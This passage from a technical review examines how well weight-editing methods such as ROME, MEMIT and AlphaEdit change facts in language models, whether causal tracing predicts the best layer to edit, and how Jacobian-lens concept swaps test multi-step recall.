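The results depend heavily on how success is measured. In the grammar experiment, the researchers divided each change in probability by the smaller of the two probabilities. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 therefore both score −1, although only the first is likely to change an answer. The shift in probability is good evidence that the neuron contributes to the choice of word, but showing that an edit controls the model's answers requires measuring what share of them changed.

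Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, partly because zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one. The low rate of changed answers is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because the editing method may be partly responsible. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, GPT-J gave the requested answer 18.1% of the time after the original knowledge-neuron edit, compared with 21.5% before editing. Applying the paper's own update to the same neurons raised the rate to 66.6%, and also using its method to select the neurons raised it to 99.8%.

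### Letting the model write its own answer

Most editing scores come from artificially easy conditions. In *teacher forcing*, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one. Suppose the new answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". The model receives "Horacio" before it produces "Coppola", even if it would have started with a different name on its own.

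Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods under more realistic conditions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. The average success rate was about 96% under the usual evaluation but 38.9% when the models wrote their own answers. On CounterFact, an existing benchmark, the average also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7%.

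To find the cause, they changed one condition at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Evaluation | ROME | MEMIT | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 0.985 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Add task instructions to the question | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.937 |
| Stop supplying the correct tokens | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.800 |
| Judge the whole answer, with no credit for partial matches | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
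| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.528 |

The last change causes the largest drop. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, then kept repeating his name. Another began with the target answer "April 1st" and continued into a false statement. Someone studying layers would not count these cases as failures of recall, because the new association reached the output, but anyone who wants to correct a model would count them as failures. Scoring both the first answer and the complete text distinguishes failures of recall from errors in the text that follows.

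### Later edits and later training

An edit can work at first and fail after later edits. ROME does well for about 10 edits in GPT-J, but its scores decline by the 32nd. Meng and colleagues found that after 10,000 sequential edits, it passed about 50% of the tests on edited prompts, on paraphrases and on neighbours, which is what choosing at random between the old and new objects would give. On another dataset, which requires the exact answer, the same procedure cut accuracy on unrelated questions from 27.0% to 0.9%. MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts in a single batch and passed 98.9% of tests on edited prompts and 73.7% of tests on neighbours, down from 83.5% on neighbours before editing.

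MEMIT, too, has more difficulty when facts are inserted one at a time. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits and then let the models write their own answers. ROME and MEMIT each succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edited questions in all three models, while further training succeeded on 22.9% to 53.1%. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT did best when the researchers inserted all 1,000 facts at once, but it still succeeded on fewer than 30% of them. In a smaller test, they gave MEMIT five batches of 20 facts. The edits from the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as the researchers added the other batches.

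This happens partly because C₀ describes keys from ordinary text and gives no special protection to recently edited facts. A new edit can therefore add scaled copies of its change to the outputs for those facts' keys, and these disturbances accumulate.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds the keys of earlier edits to the calculation. It also projects every change to W onto the null space of the sampled existing keys, which is the set of directions in which those keys have no component. In the two-dimensional example, if only the four copies of (1, 0) must be preserved, the edit can act only through the second entry of a key, so (1, 0) keeps its value exactly and (0, 1) receives the full change. If (0, 1) also had to be preserved, no direction would remain for the edit.

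Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the method's main test with 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Model | New fact on edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours before editing | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 93.4% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 96.1% | 83.4% | 75.7% |

These match the original scores closely, but the neighbours' scores still fell by about 20 percentage points in Llama 3. The mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, but a neighbouring subject's key can lie partly outside the space they span. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the estimated null space is approximate, and that the resulting leakage builds up over successive edits.

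Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened general abilities and the models' tendency to refuse unsafe requests. Results on newer models were uneven. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, 91.7% of edits succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

An attempt to reproduce AlphaEdit's scores for the consistency of generated text produced 3.4 instead of 32.4 for Llama 3. The gap is probably due to a difference in measurement, because unedited GPT-2 XL scored only 2.9 in the same attempt, whereas Meng and colleagues had reported 31.9 for it.

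Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an earlier breakdown in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. After about 2,000 successive edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost general language ability as well as the edited facts. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. A difference in batch size could explain why AlphaEdit lasted longer in the reproduction.

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to growth in the weights. They prove upper bounds on that growth. The bounds rise linearly with the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for methods that add the earlier keys. They also derive a sequential update whose bound does not rise with the number of edits. This update keeps a running sum of kkᵀ over all edits and, apart from rounding errors, produces the same matrix as one large batch. The proof takes the keys and values as given, but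 in practice an editor may have to compute them on a model that earlier edits have already changed.

For a layer sweep, restoring the original weights before each edit avoids these problems. If an edited model is kept and trained further, the training can overwrite the edit, because it may change the same matrices and nothing protects the new fact. To test this, a researcher could train the edited model and an unedited copy on the same unrelated text, testing both at intervals with the edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbourhood prompts. The unedited copy shows how much the answers drift through training alone.

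## Whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it

Many researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, as Meng and colleagues did for ROME and MEMIT. *Moir* (2026), for example, traces six models and edits the band of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. The practice assumes that a layer where restoring an activation brings back the old answer is also a good place to write a new one. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption one fact at a time and found almost no relationship between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of editing there.

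### The test on GPT-J

Hase and colleagues used the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly in their CounterFact sample. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and defined a layer's tracing effect as the largest share restored at any token. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine layers in turn (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28) and recorded the rewrite score each time. They number layers from 1, so their layer 6 is the layer 5 that Meng and colleagues used for ROME in GPT-J.

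If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than a fact with a small one. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, so facts with larger effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The researchers also pooled the edits from all the layers and used linear regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from others. They measured the quality of the predictions by R², the share of the variance in rewrite scores that the formula explains:

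R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the formula) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the overall average)

An R² of 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average score, and an R² of 1 means it predicts every score exactly.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Edit layer and tracing effect | 0.948 |

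If the regression uses only the edit layer, it predicts that layer's average score for every fact. If it also uses the tracing effect, it fits a separate straight line at each layer, so the tracing effect can matter more at some layers than at others. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 94.7% to 94.8%. This gain is statistically significant, but 652 facts edited at nine layers give 5,868 scores, and with that many scores even a relationship far too weak to be useful can be statistically significant.

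### How much was left to explain

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, where the edits failed, so most of the variation came from that layer.

The published prediction errors make it possible to estimate how much. Predicting from the edit layer left a root-mean-square error of 0.073. This corresponds to the 5.3% of variance that the layer did not explain, so the total variance was about 0.073² / 0.053 = 0.10. Now suppose that edits at the last layer scored 0 on average and edits at the other eight scored 0.98. The difference between the last layer and the rest would by itself produce a variance of

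(1/9) × (8/9) × 0.98² = 0.095

That is about 94% of the total, which nearly matches the published R². The regression therefore captured little more than ROME's failure at layer 28.

This failure occurs because there is no layer after layer 28 to carry the change from the subject to the final token. It would occur wherever the model stored the fact, so it is not evidence about where the fact is stored.

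A fairer measure is the share of the remaining variance that the tracing effect explains, which for ROME's rewrite score is 0.001 / 0.053, or about 2%. But if nearly all edits succeed, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, which no measure of location could predict. Other combinations of task, method and score left much more variance. In the table, injection means replacing the true answer with a false one, erasure means making the true answer less probable, and further training changes one MLP matrix.

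| Edit and score | R² from layer | Gain from adding tracing | Gain as a share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection by ROME, rewrite | 0.947 | 0.001 | 2% |
| Injection by MEMIT, rewrite | 0.677 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| Injection by further training, rewrite | 0.756 | 0.002 | 0.8% |
| Injection by ROME, paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.024 | 3% |
| Erasure by further training, rewrite | 0.643 | 0.003 | 0.8% |
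| Erasure by ROME, paraphrase | 0.537 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

These results largely resolve the concern. The edit layer explained only 28% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase scores, leaving most of it unexplained, yet adding the tracing effect explained only another 2.4 percentage points. Even that gain may not mean that larger tracing effects go with better edits, because R² doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the average had a somewhat negative relationship with the tracing effect at most layers.

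Some of the variation in paraphrase scores is probably noise too, because CounterFact's paraphrases begin with unrelated text. The data therefore rule out a strong relationship more firmly than a weak one.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing starts from a corrupted prompt and restores the true answer, while an ordinary edit starts from a clean prompt and installs a false one. To test whether these differences explained the result, Hase and colleagues devised four variants of the editing problem. Their example is a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, where the true answer is Spain and the false one is Sweden.

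They tried each variant with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT on five layers, further training of one layer, and further training of five layers. The last column shows the largest gain in explained variance from tracing among the four methods.

| Problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Largest gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the ordinary edit) | Clean | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
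| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Make the answer that the model gives to the noisy prompt more probable | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy subject | Make "Spain" more probable | 3.2 |

The low correlation for Fact Erasure doesn't show that location is irrelevant to deleting a fact. The edit only has to lower the probability of "Spain" after one prompt, and it can do so by adding something that suppresses the word while leaving the original association in the weights. The result may still be the most surprising one, because removing a fact would seem to require finding it.

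Fact Forcing is the problem most similar to tracing, and it gained the most. The researchers attribute this to the noisy prompt because, among the other problems, it made little difference whether the edit changed the target answer or whether it raised or lowered the probability of the same answer. A plausible reason is that tracing already tests something like the required edit. If restoring the clean MLP outputs at some layers brings back "Spain" in the noisy run, a weight change that produces similar outputs there should also bring it back.

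But the noisy prompt can't be the whole explanation. The gain was 2.7 points for further training of one layer and 3.2 for five, but only 0.3 for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. In the two training cases, tracing explained about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained, a real but weak relationship. Hase and colleagues concluded that even for Fact Forcing, it is better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

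They also repeated the comparison under other conditions:

- **Another dataset.** On ZSRE, which uses ordinary questions, the layer explained 79.5% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores and the tracing effect 4.2%.
- **Another model.** In GPT-2 XL, with edits at 14 layers, tracing added at most about 2 points.
- **Another way to locate facts.** They set the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in a clean run. The correlations with edit success were again near zero.
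- **Other scores.** Tracing added at most about 3 points for paraphrases and 2 for neighbouring subjects. With the original, unnormalised measures, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.
- **A wider window.** Tracing ten layers at a time gave nearly the same results as five.
- **One token.** Using the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME acts, produced no positive correlation at any layer.
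- **Concentrated facts.** For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were confined to a few layers, adding the effect raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929.

The last check matters most because it tests a possible explanation for the result, that every fact is spread so widely that any edit changes part of it. If that were true, tracing should have predicted edit success better for the concentrated facts.

### The best layer on average and for each fact

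Tracing could identify a good layer to edit for facts in general without identifying the best layer for any particular fact. Here is an invented example with two facts and three layers.

| Layer | Tracing effect, fact A | Tracing effect, fact B | Average tracing effect | Rewrite score for both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

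Across layers, the average tracing effect falls with the rewrite score. The two are perfectly correlated, and the averages correctly identify layer 5 as the one to edit. But someone who traced only fact B would choose layer 15, which is worse. Within any one layer, the facts have the same rewrite score, so the difference between their tracing effects predicts nothing.

The regression with both predictors tests whether the tracing effect helps distinguish facts edited at the same layer. Because the regression already accounts for the average score at each layer, a strong relationship between the layers' average tracing effects and their average scores would not improve the prediction.

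Datta and colleagues provide evidence about averages. Using ZSRE and a variant of ROME, they compared gradient-chosen layers, random layers, and a layer chosen by tracing for the whole dataset.

| Model and prompt | Random layers | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, edited prompt | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| GPT-2 XL, paraphrase | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.815 |
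| Llama 2 7B, edited prompt | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.963 |
| Llama 2 7B, paraphrase | 0.812 | 0.886 | 0.899 |
| Gemma 3 12B, edited prompt | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.954 |
| Gemma 3 12B, paraphrase | 0.769 | 0.704 | 0.880 |

Tracing did better than random choice in five of the six comparisons, so it gives some guidance on average. But the layer it identifies can be much worse than the best one. On the WikiBio dataset, editing the layer chosen by tracing in Gemma 3 gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.682, compared with 0.854 for the best single layer.

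The best layer on average also depends on what the edit has to preserve. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit distorted how the model generally describes a subject, for example by making it describe an island as a university campus. Before each edit, they had the model write five short continuations of the subject's name followed by "is a", and afterwards they measured how much less probable those texts had become. Later layers generally did better on this test, although earlier layers did better on most of the other scores. Including this test in the overall score reduced the differences between layers and shifted the best layers slightly towards the middle.

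### Two diffusion models with different results

Park and Jo compared tracing and editing across layers in LLaDA and Dream, the two diffusion language models. They edited with a version of MEMIT at the last subject token, moving a four-layer window through each model one layer at a time. They then averaged the tracing effects over the same windows and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 when the windows are in the same order on both.

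The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream. In both models, the tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers. Edit success fell with them in LLaDA, while in Dream edits kept working over a much broader range of layers.

A faulty trace is unlikely to explain the result for Dream. The researchers also located recall in that model by using gradients and by setting MLP outputs to zero. Both methods agreed with tracing at 0.98, and all three disagreed with the results of the edits.

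The 0.98 figure describes averages over many facts, so it doesn't contradict the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so their data can't show whether a fact with an unusually late trace is best edited late. The invented example above would give a rank correlation of 1 between layers even though tracing fact B points to the wrong layer.

The rank correlation also makes the agreement in LLaDA look more precise than it is. Two curves that rise and fall together have a high rank correlation, even if one falls steeply and the other barely moves. Neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, so they are far from independent observations.

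Dream has the same problem as GPT-J under ROME. When edits work at almost every layer, small differences determine how the layers rank, and tracing has little to predict. For example, in a test of a newer version of LLaDA on 100 facts, edits starting at layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 succeeded 89%, 95%, 95%, 95% and 94% of the time, so the last two windows differed by only one success.

Park and Jo chose the layers for their main editing experiments by testing edits on 500 facts, not by tracing. They ranked each window of layers by success on the edited prompts and on paraphrases. They left out the score for neighbouring subjects because edits to the windows that preserved neighbours best often failed.

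The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the largest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT, a small diffusion model built from GPT-2, the tracing effect was largest at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last subject token and 62% of the time at the first.

### One fact, several traced layers

Tracing may also be a poor guide to where to edit an individual fact because its result depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL using several wordings of each. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the strongest layer was 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. For the Space Needle, it was 18 or 14. The results tended to fall in the same broad region but did not identify a single layer for each fact.

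If such variation is measurement error, it weakens any correlation with edit success. A standard formula gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trace × reliability of the edit score)

Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements. If it were 0.4 for the trace and 0.5 for the edit score, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two would appear as 0.27. Measurement error could therefore make a moderate correlation look weak, but it would not normally reduce a strong positive one to the zero or slightly negative values found in GPT-J. Tracing each fact with several wordings and averaging the results would show how much of the low correlation is due to error.

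The variation may instead be real. In two of the Space Needle prompts, the word "downtown" seems to have brought "Seattle" into the model's top ten predictions by layer 3, long before the traced layer. The model may therefore process the same fact differently depending on the words around it. That would be just as much of a problem for anyone choosing a layer by tracing, because an edit has to work for every wording.

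### Locating a stage of recall

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that locating facts can help with editing if researchers use a different method and a more demanding test. They worked with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In one experiment, they trained only selected parts of the network to change the sport that the model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They trained the same number of weights with each selection method.

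Training only the parts chosen by causal tracing, or by a faster approximation of it, often worked no better than training the whole model. The researchers then selected the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading an athlete's sport rose fastest. These layers add the sport to the athlete's vector, which is the first stage of recall in the three-stage account.

Edits to these layers held up better when the researchers replaced the original prompt with multiple-choice questions. They also held up better under further training, which the researchers tested by retraining the edited model on the true answers for half of the athletes and checking whether the true answers for the other half came back. The researchers suggest that methods based on the final output tend to select the parts of the model that extract and format an answer. Changing those parts can alter the reply to one kind of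 prompt while leaving the old fact available to others.

This limits how far the result for GPT-J extends but doesn't overturn it, because Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for many athletes and did not test whether each athlete's best layer could be predicted. Rewrite scores, which cover only the original prompt, would miss most of the advantage Guo and colleagues found.

### Why edits work where tracing shows little

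Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add. A large enough addition towards "Paris" in the residual stream could outweigh several smaller ones towards "Seattle" from earlier or later layers. On this view, many layers could store the fact, and training happened to put it in some of them.

They also point out a difficulty with this explanation. Earlier work found that rearranging a model's layers badly damages its performance, so it should matter where information enters. (The evidence that Meng and colleagues cited pointed the other way.)

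Hochman and colleagues propose instead that an edit succeeds by changing a step that the subject's vector has to go through, whether or not that step supplies the fact.

The three tests below would help distinguish the two explanations, though no one appears to have run all three on the same facts.

| Test | If edits override other layers | If edits change a necessary step |
|---|---|---|
| Edit layers that the fact needs and layers it can do without, with the same limit on the size of the change | Similar success at both | More success at the needed layers |
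| Edit an early layer, then hold the later MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their old values | The new answer often survives | The new answer usually disappears |
| Find the layer at which the new answer becomes the top prediction | Often earlier than the original answer | About as late as the original answer |

The first test needs a limit on the size of the edit because a large enough edit may work in almost any layer. Repeating the test with progressively smaller limits would show whether small edits work better in the layers needed to recall the fact than in other layers, a difference that larger edits could hide.

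The existing evidence suggests that ROME, at least, works by overriding. Its edits scored above 96% at layers 21 and 25 of GPT-J. Hochman and colleagues found that the necessary steps were usually over by the early-to-middle layers in the two newer models they studied. If the same is true of GPT-J, edits this late can't work by changing one of those steps.

Benz and colleagues also give an example relevant to the third test. Unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" becomes the top prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace, "Germany" becomes the top prediction at layer 24, which is 18 layers earlier. One would expect this if the edit pushes the answer directly into the residual stream. However, this is a single example, and "Germany" may be easier to predict early than "South". Using ROME to reinforce "South Africa"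 at the same layer would remove that difference, because both runs would have the same answer.

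## Testing whether a change reaches related facts

An edit that adds "Germany" directly to the residual stream can change where a model says Elon Musk was born without changing its answers to questions that depend on his birthplace. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the edit affected recall, since it may only have made a word more probable. Researchers get better evidence by also asking related questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should stay the same.

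### Choosing the related questions

If a researcher intervenes in a model's layers while it processes a prompt about France, and the model then names Beijing as the capital, at least three different changes could have produced that answer. The model's answers to other questions would depend on which change occurred.

| What the intervention did | Capital of France | Language of France | Continent of France | Capital of Germany |
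|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the word "Beijing" more probable | Beijing | French | Europe | Perhaps Beijing |
| Made the model treat France as China | Beijing | Chinese | Asia | Berlin |
| Made the model treat any European country as China | Beijing | Chinese | Asia | Beijing |

The questions about language and continent test whether the intervention did more than make one word more likely, and the question about Germany tests whether the change is specific to France. The researcher has to apply the same intervention to every prompt, because one tuned separately for each question could produce the right words without altering any shared representation of the country.

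Which answers should change also depends on the intervention. An edit that only moves France's capital to Lyon should not change the model's answers about language and continent, but its answer for the river that runs through the capital should change from the Seine to the Rhône.

### Implied facts after a weight edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. If an edit gives someone a new brother, for example, the brother should gain a sibling too, and the change should hold when a prompt uses another name for the same person. Other questions cover facts that the edit should not affect. The editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND failed to make consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without editing any weights,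 gave the best scores.

MQuAKE, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues introduced the same year, tests chains of facts. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the model should also change its answer when asked who the prime minister's spouse is. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, GPT-J recalled most of the edited facts when asked directly but answered fewer than a tenth of the chained questions correctly. Before editing, it answered about 43% of them correctly, based on the original facts.

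This is probably because these methods tie the new fact to a key computed from text that names the subject. Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris. A question about "the main tower of the 1962 World's Fair" doesn't name the Space Needle, so the model first has to identify the tower. By then, the vector may already have passed the edited layers, in which case the edited MLP never receives the key that would make it add "Paris".

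### Where a model computes the two steps

Whether this explanation is right depends on where in the network each step takes place. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. The researchers found that models identified the unnamed person in the early layers and the final answer in later ones.

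They suspected that some wrong answers occur because the second step starts too late, in layers that no longer have the necessary fact. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it more layers for the second step. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Some of these successes may be luck, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of layers worked. But the result fits the explanation for MQuAKE that an edit confined to early layers can fail to affect a step that happens in later ones.

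*Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) reports that the final answer can become readable from a model's activations at an earlier layer than the intermediate answer, contrary to the expected order. This could happen even if the model doesn't compute the steps in reverse. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur together, so the song's title may make her name readable before the model has identified the performer. To test whether the model uses the intermediate answer, researchers need to change it and check whether the final answer changes to match.

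### How the Jacobian lens works

To change a concept, a researcher needs to know which part of an activation represents it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens for this purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens links each token in the vocabulary to a direction in each layer, based on how that direction affects the model's output at the current and later tokens.

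A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Write h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. The lens for layer ℓ is

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, over every token t, and over t itself and every later token t′. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

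lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J(ℓ)h))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last vector into vocabulary scores, and norm is the rescaling just before it. If J(ℓ) left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens, the direct conversion into vocabulary scores that Geva and colleagues used. Each row of W_U × J(ℓ) is the direction for one token.

Averaging the Jacobian over many unrelated prompts keeps concepts separate. In a prompt that asks for a capital, strengthening the representation of France raises the score of "Paris", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone wouldn't separate the country from the city. Such effects mostly cancel in the average.

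The Jacobian lens can show intermediate steps earlier than the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026) applies both to the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appears in the Jacobian lens at layer 21, whereas "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens's directions also influence the output more. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate concept in two-step questions, the KL divergence was about twice as large with the Jacobian lens as with the logit lens.

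Later work examines the averaging. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, in several open models, lens directions persist across layers, tokens and contexts more consistently than random directions do. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that most of the useful signal comes from a small share of the token pairs (t, t′) and that the rest mostly add noise. If so, averaging only the strongest pairs could give better directions.

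### Swapping two concepts

To replace France with China, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation alone. If V is the matrix whose two columns are the directions for France and China, then

c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(swapped c − c)

Here c holds the two amounts, or coordinates, and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The pseudoinverse avoids counting twice anything the two directions share, which would happen if we just projected the activation onto each direction.

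For example, suppose the direction for France is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for China is (0.6, 0.8, 0). These directions overlap, as expected for two countries. An activation of (5.6, 0.8, 2) contains 5 units of France, 1 unit of China and a remainder of (0, 0, 2). After the swap, it contains 1 unit of France, 5 units of China and the same remainder, which gives (4, 4, 2).

A swap at double strength applies the same change twice. In this example, that leaves −3 units of France and 9 of China, amounts that might never occur in an ordinary run, so a success at double strength is weaker evidence about how the model normally recalls a fact.

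### Finding the band of layers

The researchers applied the swap at every token position across a band of layers. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. Several statistics changed together at about layer 38 and again at about layer 92.

| Statistic | Before layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
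| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Jumps |
| How strongly the lens scores favour a few words | Almost no preference | Strong preference | Falls |
| How long one word stays at the top across neighbouring tokens | About as long as in shuffled text | Much longer | Falls back |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens directions span | Small | Large | Larger still |

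In the middle band, the lens shows words that persist across tokens and are not just the next output word. The sampling makes the band's boundaries uncertain by about four percentage points. Gurnee and colleagues also say they placed the upper boundary partly after the fact, without a principled definition of where the band ends.

All four statistics come from the lens, so the lower boundary could reflect the lens's weakness in early layers. To check this, the researchers blended the starting vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", varying the proportions from all one country to all the other. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This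 test didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes around that layer.

There is good reason not to assume that earlier layers lack the relevant facts just because the facts can't be read from them. Hochman and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, which is a different model, the subject's vector was on average already sufficient for the right answer about 14% of the way through the layers.

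### Results of the 192 swaps

The main test of implied facts used four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members, with four questions about each member. Four members give 12 ordered pairs, such as France to China, so there were 48 trials per category and 192 in all. A trial succeeded if the model's most probable answer became the right one for the concept the researchers had swapped in.

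The swap succeeded in 76 trials (40%) at ordinary strength and in 101 (53%) at double strength. Success at ordinary strength varied greatly by category. Countries accounted for 42 of the 76 successes, the 96 trials with months and animals accounted for the other 34, and number words had none.

In the country tests, only six of the 48 trials failed. Even if each failure affected a different pair, all four related answers changed for at least six of the 12 country pairs. The same swap produced "Beijing", "Chinese" or "Asia" depending on the question, which it couldn't have done by promoting a single word. However, the 48 trials cover only four countries, so they are far from 48 independent tests.

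When the swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, although the intended answer often moved up the ranking. Failures were most common when the activation contained little of the original concept's direction. The directions for number words were the most weakly present in the activations. To explain this, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers without using these directions, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for the number words.

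### Swapping an unspoken step

A harder test changes a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answered "6". They repeated this with 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

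The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", and the one for "ant" some of "6". The swap could then change the answer without the model deriving it from the animal. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the animals or the numbers over different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked only because the animal directions contained some of the number directions, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as the animal, took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the model follows the same order in the other 30%.

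The steps are easier to separate in an arithmetic example. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 much more likely to answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same inserted number led to different answers because different operations remained to be done, which would not happen if the swap simply inserted a final answer.

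In Opus 4.5, the researchers changed each value at one layer at a time, using average activations instead of lens directions. Changing 21 altered the answer at around layer 71, changing 42 at around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. These results support the order that Biran and colleagues described, though here even the first step takes effect late in the network. They also show that readability alone is a poor guide to order, because an answer that becomes readable early may not control the output until much later.

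The lens directions account for only a small part of the model's representation of an intermediate concept. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each intermediate by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. A combination of 25 lens directions typically explained 10 to 15% of that representation's variance. Swapping only this part produced the intended answer in 61% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 28%. When they swapped everything else but held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the rate fell to 6%. The rest of the representation therefore affected the answer mainly through the small part captured by the lens.

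### Answers that did not change

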